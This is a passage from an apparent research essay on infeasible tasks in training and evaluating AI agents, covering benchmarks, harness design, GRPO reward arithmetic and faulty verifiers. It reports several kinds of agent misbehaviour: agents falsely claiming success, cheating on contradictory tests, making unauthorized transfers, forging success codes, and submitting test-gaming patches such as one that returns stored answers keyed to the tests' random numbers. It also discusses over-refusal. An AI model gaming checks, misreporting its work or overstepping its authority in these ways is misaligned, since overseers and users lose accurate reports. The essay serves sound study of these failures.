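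Computer-use agents would be a natural place to test the approach, because a command for declining and a way to score it already exist. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes one such agent, trained with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. Its developers generated the training tasks from goals that a program can check in the computer's final state, a procedure that does not naturally produce infeasible tasks. About 10 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena are infeasible, and leaving them out of the evaluation raised the agent's average success rate by up to 3 to 5 points. A 5-point gain means the agent scored about 50 points lower on the infeasible tasks than on the rest.

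Part of that gap comes from how the tasks are labeled, rather than from agents failing to notice obstacles. Some of the tasks are infeasible only with mouse and keyboard, and an agent that can also write code may complete them. The benchmark then marks a real success as wrong because only giving up counts as correct. If a developer used the same labels in training, the agent would lose reward for finding a solution that the task's writers had missed.

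Another way to create infeasible tasks, used in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, is to remove tools that every successful attempt had used. This resembles blocking a junction in UnsolvableQA's mazes, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the task is infeasible. A program can check every other route through a maze, but an agent might complete a task without the removed tool in a way that no earlier attempt had tried. The method reduces this risk by using only tasks with a fixed list of tools, so the agent cannot fetch a replacement. It was published as a way to evaluate agents, but a developer could also train them with it by rewarding them for naming the missing tool, and could use the original version of each task to check for over-refusal.

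## The case for changing the agent's instructions and control software instead

Rewarding infeasibility reports in training makes sense if the model lacks an ability that training can supply, but a model may already notice that SymPy's files are read-only, mention it in its notes, and still announce that it has repaired `kernS`. Some researchers think this failure is common and that the remedy is a harness that makes the agent act on what it has noticed. The developer could then keep filtering unsolvable tasks out of the training data. Changing a harness also costs much less than changing a model, and it cannot cause the collapse into constant refusal that Che and colleagues produced by training.

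### Noticing an obstacle without acting on it

Chen and colleagues, of Salesforce AI Research, measured the gap between noticing that a task is infeasible and acting on it. They created blocked versions of feasible tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from the retail part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated shop customers. Some blocked tasks lack a prerequisite, like the request for eleven records when only five existed. Others have conflicting or insufficient requirements. A third type, called a trap, looks feasible until the agent discovers a problem while working, such as an order that belongs to a different customer. Each setting has 96 blocked tasks, and the feasible originals are used to check whether agents refuse tasks they could complete.

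A rollout on a blocked task can pass four steps:

1. The agent identifies the obstacle.
2. It does not fabricate a result.
3. It formally abandons the task, which on Terminal-Bench means writing a file called `infeasible.md`.
4. It gives the correct reason for abandoning it.

The strict standard requires all four, and the agent must have written the report itself. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, using a harness that explained how to abandon a task. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84 per cent) but met the strict standard in only 26 (41 per cent).

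The other 28 tasks may not all be cases where the agent understood that the task was impossible and carried on anyway. The first step uses fixed rules to detect cues in the agent's record, so an agent may pass it by briefly mentioning the obstacle. An agent that explains the problem in its final message but never writes the file fails the third step.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 estimate, separately from doing the work, how likely it was that each task could be completed. It rated the feasible task as more likely than the blocked one in about 89 per cent of Terminal-Bench pairs and 63 per cent of retail pairs; guessing would give 50 per cent in both. The view that the model can already distinguish feasible tasks from blocked ones therefore fits the command-line results well but the retail results poorly.

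The Terminal-Bench results are evidence against the strongest claim about filtered training, that training on solvable tasks leaves an agent unable to recognize infeasible ones. They do not rule out harm from filtering, because the study does not establish which tasks OpenAI used to train GPT-5.5, and a model could learn to recognize obstacles from ordinary text before any reinforcement learning. Filtered training could still make an agent less likely to report the obstacles it notices.

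In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same gap in 17 models. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, each with one version on which the agent should act and one on which it should decline or ask for clarification. When the obstacle appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had returned the decisive information, though the model may have overlooked it. In some individual rollouts, however, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorized transfers of $500.

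Other failures in the same benchmark have a different cause. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An instruction to act on known obstacles would not have helped, because they had not yet detected one. They needed to check the rest of the request before doing something irreversible.

### A way to stop, and an instruction to use it

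The simplest change to an agent's instructions and control software is to tell it when to stop and give it a way to do so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tried both measures on coding tasks with tests altered to contradict the task description. The agents could see the tests but were told to follow the description, so any run that passed the tests had cheated.

On single-function problems with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt told them only to implement the description and leave the tests alone. A stricter prompt, which told them to check the tests for errors and to stop and explain if they found any, reduced cheating to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems.

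The prompt's wording mattered less on larger tasks from SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of tasks with a loose prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one. The harness may have weakened the instruction's effect, because it returned failed submissions with feedback and made the agent complete a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run at once by flagging the task for human intervention. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a relatively small loss in performance on the original tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These figures count only cheating, so they do not show how often an agent that stopped gave the right reason.

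Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, compared a bare permission to quit with explicit instructions about when to quit. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and potentially harmful consequences, such as bank transfers. These tasks are risky and underspecified, and many of them are not strictly infeasible. A judge model rated each rollout's safety from 0 to 3. The results for five of the models were:

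| Model | Tasks quit, bare permission (per cent) | Tasks quit, explicit instructions (per cent) | Safety: no option / permission / instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0 | 72.2 | 1.01 / 1.46 / 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 57.6 | 0.89 / 1.27 / 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 11.8 | 1.78 / 1.75 / 2.11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.8 | 34.7 | 0.88 / 1.21 / 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 7.6 | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.40 |

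Across all 12 models, permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 points, and explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the instructions, although GPT-4o's fell by about a quarter. Quitting does not explain all of the safety gains. With permission alone, Qwen 3 8B quit only four tasks, which could have raised its average safety by at most 0.08, but the average rose by 0.33. The longer prompt may have made the model more careful, or the ratings may be noisy. The study also has no matching set of safe, fully specified tasks, so it does not measure how often the same instructions would make an agent quit work it should finish.

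A harness can also intervene without relying on the model's judgment. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if a required input is missing, if the agent cannot confirm the current state, or if nobody has authorized the action. For example, it would block a payroll call to give Sarah a bonus until the user specified which Sarah, how much and why. In a preliminary evaluation with seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, while usability on authorized tasks was 75 to 92 per cent. Such checks suit obstacles the designer can anticipate. A check for write access would catch the read-only `kernS` task, but no general rule about tool calls would reveal that six of the requested records never existed.

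Dividing the work between agents may help too: *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* reports that multi-agent designs significantly reduced false continuation.

### Searching for a better harness

GPT-5.5 had a way to stop in the Terminal-Bench baseline but met the strict standard in fewer than half of the tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore used an existing procedure, HarnessX, to search automatically for a better harness. A second copy of GPT-5.5 reads the records of earlier rollouts and proposes three altered harnesses, with changes to the prompts, control flow or tool descriptions. The agent attempts every search task once under each, and the best-scoring harness goes into the next round. The search runs for eight rounds without changing the model's weights.

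They ran two searches in each setting. One rewarded only correct reports on blocked tasks, by the strict standard. The other gave equal credit for a correct report on a blocked task and a solution to a feasible one. The results on the tasks used in the search were:

| Setting and search objective | Blocked tasks correctly reported (per cent) | Feasible tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, reports only | 45.3 → 93.8 | not part of the search |
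| Terminal-Bench, reports and solutions | 53.1 → 76.6 | 55.8 → 72.1 |
| Retail, reports only | 42.2 → 60.9 | not part of the search |
| Retail, reports and solutions | 40.6 → 51.6 | 40.6 → 62.5 |

Most of the improvement in the combined Terminal-Bench search came in the first round, which raised the overall score from 54 to 72 per cent. The winning harness had a revised system prompt and a new component called ExitFeasibilityCheck, and it dropped an earlier self-verification step. Seven more rounds added less than 3 points.

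The 93.8 per cent result is weaker support than it seems for the view that agents need only a push to act on what they know, because the paper's figures imply that the search also made the agent better at noticing obstacles. At the start, the agent identified the obstacle in 43 of 64 tasks and correctly reported it in 29. At the end, it identified 62 and correctly reported 60. Unnoticed obstacles fell by 19, and obstacles noticed but not correctly reported fell by 12. A better harness seems to have made the agent look for obstacles as well as report the ones it found.

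Requiring the agent to write the report itself prevents such a search from raising the score by having the harness write it. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues let the harness write the abandonment file after inspecting the environment. It did so for 53 of the 64 blocked tasks, which would have scored 83 per cent under a rule that checked only for the file. Under the authorship rule the score was zero, because the agent had written none of the files. A user might not care who wrote a correct report, but these files are not evidence of the model's own judgment. The test also covered only blocked tasks, so it does not show how often such a harness would abandon feasible ones.

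### How far the gains carry over

Luck alone cannot explain a rise from 29 to 60 correct reports out of 64, but the search may have found a harness that suits those 64 tasks in particular. Testing this requires blocked tasks that the search never used. Chen and colleagues have no complete result from such a test on Terminal-Bench, so nobody knows how much of the largest gain would carry over to new tasks.

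The retail test has 32 blocked and 32 feasible tasks, each attempted once. With the harness selected only for correct reports, the agent correctly reported 8 of the blocked tasks, the same as with the initial harness, but the number of feasible tasks it solved fell from 19 to 9. It did not wrongly abandon any feasible tasks, so this loss would not show up in a count of over-refusals. With the harness selected for both reports and solutions, the agent made 10 correct reports and solved 19 feasible tasks, but two extra reports in single runs are not reliable evidence of improvement.

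The retail results also show that better judgment does not automatically produce better reports. Under the harness selected only for reports, GPT-5.5 gave the feasible task the higher probability 86 per cent of the time, up from 63 per cent, but its number of correct reports on the same blocked tasks did not change. This is good evidence that there is a gap between judgment and action, and that searching for a better harness does not reliably close it.

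The harnesses did worst on traps. All three scored zero on the 11 traps among the new retail tasks, even when Chen and colleagues ignored the agent's stated reason. This weakness may be specific to GPT-5.5 or to these tasks, because Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference in difficulty between obstacles visible at the start and those that appeared later. The type of obstacle mattered more in their benchmark, where agents handled missing tools better than conflicting evidence.

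A simpler option is to ask the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. With the retail harness selected for both objectives, this corrected 58 per cent of the agent's wrong judgments about feasibility and made 2.5 per cent of its right ones wrong. On Terminal-Bench, it corrected none of the failures to abandon blocked tasks, and about 13 per cent of the blocked tasks the agent had abandoned no longer met the strict standard afterwards. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the tasks used in the search, so the results are weak evidence about new tasks.

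A change of harness can also affect one model much more than another. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own harness to one called OpenClaw, its rate of correct abstention rose from 79.0 to 92.2 per cent, while its success on tasks where it should act fell from 76.1 to 69.5 per cent. The move also changed the service that ran the model, which may account for part of the difference. The same switch changed GPT-5.5's rate of correct abstention only slightly, from 61.2 to 58.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues report some evidence that a harness can help more than one model. In an early check, a harness found for GPT-5.5 raised GPT-4o's score from 37.5 to 81.3 per cent, though by a different measure from their strict standard.

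A harness that works well for a given model protects only the people who use that harness. Many companies buy access to a model or download it, then build their own agents with their own prompts, tools and stopping rules. The model's developer can recommend a feasibility check or a way to stop, but only what the model learned in training reaches every user.

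## Does the filter remove a signal, or was there none to remove?

How much a filter harms the agent depends on what the agent would have learned from the dropped tasks. Suppose the agent attempts the version of the `kernS` task in which it cannot write to SymPy's files, and of eight rollouts, one honestly reports the missing access and seven falsely claim a repair. The training method uses a formula to turn these outcomes into an update, so most of the effect of keeping or dropping the task can be calculated. The result depends on whether reports earn a reward, which baseline the method subtracts, and what the filter counts. The results for the four arrangements below are derivations, and nobody seems to have checked them by training agents on infeasible tasks with and without a filter.

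### Only success earns a reward, and the group sets the baseline

Under plain GRPO with a reward for success only, all eight rollouts earn 0, so each has zero advantage. Training on the task therefore makes neither the honest report nor the false claims more or less likely, and dropping it removes no signal about reporting. The filter mainly saves the developer the computation for eight rollouts.

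A penalty on length is an exception. Reflection AI gave each of Beam's rollouts, including failed ones, a penalty that grew with its length. Suppose the agent that reports the missing access stops early and receives a penalty of 0.02, while the other seven keep working and receive 0.10 each. After division by the standard deviation, the early stop has an advantage of about +2.65 and the others have about −0.38 each. A single success among eight rollouts would produce the same numbers, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The company calls its method "GRPO-style" but doesn't give the formula, so it may not use this division. Without it, the early stop's advantage would be only 0.07. Either way, the update favours stopping early regardless of honesty, so an agent that falsely announced a repair after the same number of steps would gain just as much.

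In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in models they rewarded for both correct answers and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated, which they say often led to reward hacking. They therefore keep only groups with at least one correct answer. Their filter also discards groups whose answers were about equally fast, so their test of it does not show how much harm the all-wrong groups did.

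*DAPO* penalizes answers that come close to the length limit, but its filter depends only on how many answers are correct. It drops a group in which every answer failed, even when the length penalty has given those answers different rewards. In that case the filter does remove a signal, but only one about length.

The original version of GRPO also penalizes drift from the starting model. This penalty still applies when every advantage is zero, and it pulls the model back towards its earlier behavior on such tasks. If the starting model sometimes reported obstacles, keeping infeasible tasks might help preserve that habit while training on other tasks weakens it. *DAPO* omits the penalty, so keeping infeasible tasks would not have this effect under its recipe.

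Some methods also rescale advantages across the whole batch. If they first subtract each group's average reward, as Hu and colleagues do, the advantages in a group with identical rewards stay at zero. Each group's advantages add up to zero, so the batch average they subtract next is also zero.

### Only success earns a reward, and the baseline comes from elsewhere

If the method instead subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, not the group's, and 40 per cent of the rollouts in the batch pass, each failed rollout has an advantage of about −0.82 after scaling. On the read-only task, the update then lowers the probability of all eight rollouts, including the honest report.

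Keeping the task does not train honesty away on average, because the effects of the penalties cancel out. Making a false claim less likely makes every other ending slightly more likely, including a report. Suppose the ending is a single choice and the model reports one time in eight. Penalizing one report then lowers the model's score for reporting by 0.72 (0.82 × 7/8), while penalizing one false claim raises it by 0.10 (0.82 × 1/8), so seven false claims exactly offset one report.

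In practice, one group will contain two reports and the next none, so the task still adds noise. Dividing each rollout's contribution by its length also upsets the balance, because it strengthens the push against each word of a short report, as with AERO's penalties. Dropping the task removes the noise and, where the method divides by length, the penalty on honest reports.

Xu and Ding's baseline is a running estimate that stays at zero for a task the model has never passed, so failures on that task have zero advantage until the method subtracts the batch's average advantage. While the model is improving, its rewards tend to exceed the estimates. The batch average is then positive, and subtracting it makes every rollout of the infeasible task slightly less likely. If the model were getting worse, the subtraction would make every rollout slightly more likely. In both cases, an honest report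 and a false claim are treated the same.

Methods that use a second network to forecast the reward can credit steps in the same rollout differently. In the simplest version, a step's advantage is the change in the forecast. Suppose the forecast falls from 0.4 to 0.05 when the system refuses the agent's attempt to write to the file, and then to 0 when the agent gives up. The refused attempt gets −0.35 and giving up gets −0.05, while further tinkering that leaves the forecast at 0.05 would get 0. On ordinary tasks the same attempt succeeds and raises the forecast, so training with an accurate network would not discourage the attempt overall, but it would still favor carrying on over giving up.

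If a training method rewards only success, giving up is never the better choice. On a feasible task, an agent that gives up earns 0, while one that carries on sometimes earns 1. Training on the tasks that remain after filtering therefore teaches the agent to carry on. Putting infeasible tasks back would not counteract this, because both choices earn 0 on those tasks. A developer who wants agents to report infeasible tasks has to change the reward first.

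### Reports earn a reward, but the filter counts only solutions

Suppose the developer now gives 1 point for a correct report, but has already screened the tasks by their pass rate on the ordinary tests. The read-only task's pass rate is zero no matter how many rollouts report the obstacle, so the screen removes the task before any report can receive the point.

The screen in *ProgAgent* would have this effect. It counts the rollouts that a pass-or-fail verifier accepts, and it removed 35 of 250 candidate tasks because their pass rates fell outside the permitted range at one or more sizes. If a developer added a reward for reports after such a screen, the only infeasible tasks left would be those on which the verifier had accepted at least one rollout.

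In this arrangement the filter does remove a useful signal, because without it the update would have favoured the honest report.

A filter applied during training can also remove a signal. If an agent attempts a task eight times, correctly reports once that the task is infeasible, and falsely claims success the other seven times, none of the attempts contains a correct solution. *DAPO*'s rule therefore discards the whole group, even though the attempts earned different rewards. A developer can avoid this by making "infeasible" the reference answer for such tasks. If the filter runs before training instead, the developer can add the infeasible tasks back after filtering. Both solutions require knowing which tasks are infeasible.

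### Reports earn a reward, and the filter compares rewards

A filter can instead discard a group only when all its rewards are equal. If a correct report earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an infeasible task stays in training only while some rollouts report the obstacle and others do not:

| Correct reports among eight rollouts | Advantage of each report | Advantage of each other rollout | Does the filter keep the group? |
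|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | No |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | Yes |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | Yes |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | none | No |

If one of eight rollouts reports the task as infeasible and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +2.65 for the report and −0.38 for each of the other rollouts. This strongly reinforces reporting while reports are still rare.

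If no rollout in a group reports the obstacle, the group has zero advantage whether or not the filter discards it, so the filter removes no signal. The difficulty is getting a first report. If the model reports an obstacle once in a hundred rollouts, about one in 13 groups of eight contains a report. If it reports once in a thousand, only about one in 125 does. Guan and colleagues found starting report rates of 0 per cent on many of their puzzles, so they inserted refusals into the groups.

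An agent can learn a behaviour even if it very rarely shows it at the start. The AI company Prime Intellect ran experiments in which certain keywords earned a hidden reward, and found that reinforcement learning amplified even patterns that were almost absent at first, only more slowly. Those experiments concerned reward hacking, but the advantage formula is the same for all rewarded behaviour, so rare reports that a task is infeasible should also spread slowly if they earn a reward.

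At the other end, a group in which all eight rollouts report the obstacle provides no further training signal. If the filter runs during training and the system keeps sampling the task, the task provides a signal again as soon as some rollouts stop reporting the obstacle. A filter that permanently deletes the task removes this chance to correct the agent.

### The infeasible tasks that survive a pass-rate filter

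No agent can properly complete an infeasible task, so a pass-rate filter keeps such a task only if the verifier wrongly accepts a rollout. On the read-only `kernS` task, for example, an agent might leave a file elsewhere in the container that makes the test program report success. The pass rate would then be above zero, and the filter would keep the task.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 infeasible tasks. For 900 of them, the verifier never passes an attempt, and for the other 100, it wrongly passes one attempt in 20. If a developer makes eight attempts at each task, the filter removes all 900 and leaves about 34 of the other 100. It has removed nearly 97 per cent of the infeasible tasks, but the share of them with a faulty verifier has risen from 10 per cent to 100. More attempts make this worse, with about 96 of the 100 surviving after 64 attempts, but they also help the developer keep tasks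 that are hard but sound.

If one of the eight training rollouts on a surviving task cheats and the other seven fail, the cheat gets the same +2.65 as the honest report in the table above. Rewarding reports does not remove this problem, because if one rollout reports the obstacle, another cheats and six fail, the report and the cheat each get +1.73.

The filter does not create these cheats. If the developer kept all 1,000 tasks and rewarded only success, the same rollouts would fool the same verifiers and get the same advantages, and the agent would still learn nothing from the honest failures. But when a trainer replaces the discarded groups with groups that have mixed results, cheats can make up a larger share of the training. Under a success-only reward and a group baseline, leaving aside length and drift penalties, an agent can learn only to cheat from an infeasible task, with or without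 the filter.

Better thresholds can't make a pass-rate filter distinguish earned passes from hacked ones, because both are recorded as passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that no monitor can tell from the training record alone whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks, because the record has the same distribution in both cases. A developer needs independent information about which responses are correct.

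### Evidence for the selection effect

No published study seems to measure how many infeasible tasks survive a pass-rate filter in a training set, or what share of the survivors have verifiers that can be fooled. Reflection AI gives a related warning that impossible questions can lead to hacking, citing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the Hugging Face incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that many agents in a cybersecurity evaluation began looking for ways to cheat, and that these agents usually had a task that was impossible by mistake. Each task required the agent to break into a program through a particular flaw, but in the impossible tasks the flaw did not allow a break-in.

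The agents also worked out how to produce the secret code that would prove success. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built that check, so the cheat would have worked. The evaluation thus contained impossible tasks with a verifier that could be fooled. A pass-rate filter would keep such tasks once an agent had cheated on them. But because the study covers only behaviour in an evaluation, it supports the claim that impossible tasks prompt agents to cheat without showing whether training on such tasks teaches them to.

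In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the records behind a new version of Terminal-Bench, including trials in which they told agents to pass by any available route. Among 125 tasks that no agent had passed in an ordinary trial, they classed four as passable only by bypassing the verifier. Their figures imply that for at least three of the four, nobody had seen a reference solution pass. Those tasks could be infeasible, or their reference solutions may not have been tested. A filter that counted every pass would keep all four tasks and drop the other 121. Four tasks are too few to estimate a rate, and agents might not have found the bypasses without an instruction to cheat.

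Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also compared tasks that reviewers had rejected for different reasons. Tasks with a hackable verifier had an average pass rate of 41 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ambiguous or underspecified tasks and 18 per cent for broken or erratic ones. A filter that prefers medium pass rates would therefore favour the hackable tasks. The categories are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons in a single pass over the review threads. The hackable tasks may also have been feasible, and agents may have solved many of them properly.

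Feasible tasks show a similar pattern. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude found such patches for 28 tasks. In 134 public submissions to the benchmark, agents passed those 28 tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of the gap arose because Claude could only hack tasks whose tests it could pass at all. A smaller difference remained when Rajan combined three runs of the attack and compared the hackable tasks only with others that Claude could pass. The result shows that pass rates are higher in general on tasks whose tests can be fooled, but it does not measure the effect on infeasible tasks, because all these tasks have known solutions.

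Rajan also checked the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent trained to imitate rollouts whose patches had passed the tests. He ran 873 of these patches, all of which differed from the reference solution, and a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. One wrong fix checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. On a second dataset, drawn from R2E-Gym, the rate was 5.4 per cent. No person checked the labels, and a second model's labels gave a somewhat higher rate for the first dataset. Both datasets consist of tasks that have a solution, so the rates don't apply to infeasible tasks, where every accepted patch is wrong by definition.

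How much harm such passes do in training is less certain. Rajan makes no claim about it, but mentions an experiment with GRPO on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. That experiment did not involve agents working on infeasible tasks.

Some of Reflection AI's precautions are relevant to this problem. Grading each software patch in a separate container would make the planted file in the `kernS` example ineffective. As Beam found new ways to cheat, the company also revised the instructions for the judge model that looked for reward hacking. Rollouts that the judge flagged got the same reward as failed attempts of equal length.

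If the judge catches every cheat on an infeasible task, all the rollouts fail again and differ only in length. If it misses one in a group of eight, that cheat still gets close to +2.65. Better detection therefore makes these updates less frequent but no weaker. It also gives the agent no reason to report the obstacle, since an honest report earns no more than any other failure of the same length.

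## Can an infeasible task be told from one that is only too hard?

A developer who wants to reward agents for reporting infeasible tasks has to know which tasks are infeasible. A pass rate of zero is not enough to establish this, because the task may only be too hard for the current model. Better labels come from people or models who examine the task, or from tasks that a developer has made infeasible on purpose. All of these labels can be wrong, and errors matter more for a reward than for a filter, because a wrong label in a reward trains the agent to do the wrong thing, while a filter that drops a sound task loses only one training example.

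### What repeated failure proves

A model that solves a task 5 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of failing 8 attempts in a row, and about a 4 per cent chance of failing 64 in a row. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, even 100 attempts will often all fail.

What a run of failures implies also depends on how common infeasible tasks are. Let q be the share of tasks that are infeasible, and p the model's pass rate on each of the others. After n failures and no success, Bayes' rule gives

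probability that the task is infeasible = q ÷ (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose a pool of 1,000 tasks contains 200 infeasible ones, and the model solves each of the other 800 in 5 per cent of its attempts. On average, these tasks would remain unsolved:

| Attempts at each task | Infeasible tasks unsolved | Feasible tasks unsolved | Share of unsolved tasks that are infeasible (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
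| 8 | 200 | 531 | 27 |
| 16 | 200 | 352 | 36 |
| 32 | 200 | 155 | 56 |
| 64 | 200 | 30 | 87 |

Eight failed attempts raise the probability that a task is infeasible only from 20 to 27 per cent, so a developer who labelled every such task infeasible would be wrong about most of them. Reaching 95 per cent would take 85 failed attempts per task, or about 17 hours of agent time at Beam's median of 12 minutes per attempt.

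Even these figures rest on favourable assumptions. If the model solves half of the feasible tasks on just 1 per cent of attempts, then after 64 attempts only 47 per cent of the unsolved tasks are infeasible. Repeated failure is also less conclusive when validation has already removed most infeasible tasks. If they make up 2 per cent of the pool and the model solves the feasible ones on 5 per cent of attempts, a task left unsolved after 64 attempts has only a 35 per cent chance of being infeasible.

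### Changing the tools instead of repeating the attempt

A stronger model can show that a task is feasible by solving it. If the stronger model also fails, the task may still be only too hard, or it may be infeasible for every model, for example because a tool is missing.

In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same software tasks with two sets of tools. In the code-only condition, an agent could edit the source, run commands and test its changes. In the other condition, it could also see and operate the running application. Some requirements appeared only on the screen. For instance, one mobile task required gears to move as shown in a drawing that was displayed in the application but wasn't in the code.

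Seven models each attempted 20 tasks that involved configuring and running software services, once using only code and once with access to the screen. They succeeded in 1 of 140 attempts without the screen and 82 of 140 with it, and individual models' success rates rose from 0–5 per cent to 40–80 per cent. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed no tasks without the screen and 16 with it. Anyone who saw only the code-only results might have concluded that the tasks were too hard for today's models.

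Across the whole benchmark, the improvement came mostly from tasks that depended on material in the application. Where the instructions and code specified everything, the screen made almost no difference on average. A developer could use the same comparison to diagnose unsolved tasks. If the success rate jumps when the agent gets one more tool, it probably lacked that tool. But the developer has to guess what is missing and be able to supply it, and if the agent still fails, the task could be either infeasible or only too hard.

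While building the benchmark, Wang and colleagues also reviewed failed trials step by step. If they found an ambiguous description, a fault in the running software or a defective verifier, they corrected the task. If the agent had misread the screen or made a bad repair, they built a simpler variant that isolated the difficult step. Success on the variant suggests that the original task was too hard for the agent in a particular respect, which is more informative than another failure on the original.

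### Successes can mislead too

A genuine success proves that a task is feasible, but an agent can also pass by remembering details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's audit had identified as almost impossible. One of these tasks comes from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django. An agent without that memory could do everything the description asked and still fail.

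Models can also look up the answer instead of remembering it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A pass by either method does not show that an agent could have worked out the solution from the description and the unrepaired code.

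### How many validated tasks are still faulty

The best figures on faults that remain after validation come from two audits OpenAI published in 2026. Both audits covered benchmarks rather than training data, but developers build many training tasks the same way.

| | SWE-bench Verified (February 2026) | SWE-bench Pro (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks that people examined | 138 | 286 |
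| How OpenAI chose them | The model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automatic filter flagged them |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks that people judged faulty | 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 | 249 |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16 per cent | 34 per cent |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. The later audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults should be more common, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, about one in six of the 500 has a serious fault despite passing both the execution check and the expert review.

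In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to change pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it reads type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description left out. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

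OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. Agents reviewed the 286 flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. The other 445 tasks did not get the same close review, so more faults may remain.

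These figures include broken tasks that models can still pass, so they do not estimate how many tasks are infeasible. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and weak tests make a task too easy to pass. The best models also pass 80.3 per cent of the public set. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would pass only 70 per cent, so the broken tasks that the best model passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. A pass-rate filter would not have removed those tasks for being unsolved.

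A task whose tests reject correct work may still be feasible in the sense that matters for a report. An agent can do what the pyreverse request asks, and a user would probably be satisfied. If a developer labelled the task infeasible because its tests are unreasonable, training would reward the agent for declining work it could have done well. The label has to describe an obstacle the agent could find, not just tests it cannot pass.

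### Using models as judges

Having five engineers review each of millions of tasks would be impractical, so developers use models instead. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the reviewing agents could read the repository, run the tests and study failed attempts. Repository access mattered because nearby code often resolves ambiguities in the task description.

OpenAI reports that no flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. The totals suggest that "flagged" refers to the 200 tasks that the agents marked as broken. If so, the agents raised no false alarms by the engineers' standard, but they missed about a fifth of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. The comparison may overstate the agents' accuracy, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. The agents and engineers agreed less often about what was wrong, with an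 overlap of 74 per cent on the kinds of fault. This would matter if a reward depended on the reason an agent gives, because a judge that recognized a broken task but misidentified the fault could reject a correct report.

Beam's task-health judges come closest to what a developer would need, because they examined groups in which every rollout had failed and looked for the cause. Reflection AI gives no error rate for them. It used their findings to diagnose problems in its tasks, not to reward reports. It also checked whether nearly identical patches had received different grades, which would point to a grading fault however hard the task was.

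The company also had an ambiguity judge, which could produce stronger evidence. It looked for tasks whose description allowed several reasonable solutions but whose tests accepted only some of them. Where practical, it wrote one of the other solutions and ran the tests on it. If the tests rejected a solution that satisfied the description, that showed the task was faulty. Infeasibility is harder to demonstrate this way, because one failed solution does not prove that every solution would fail.

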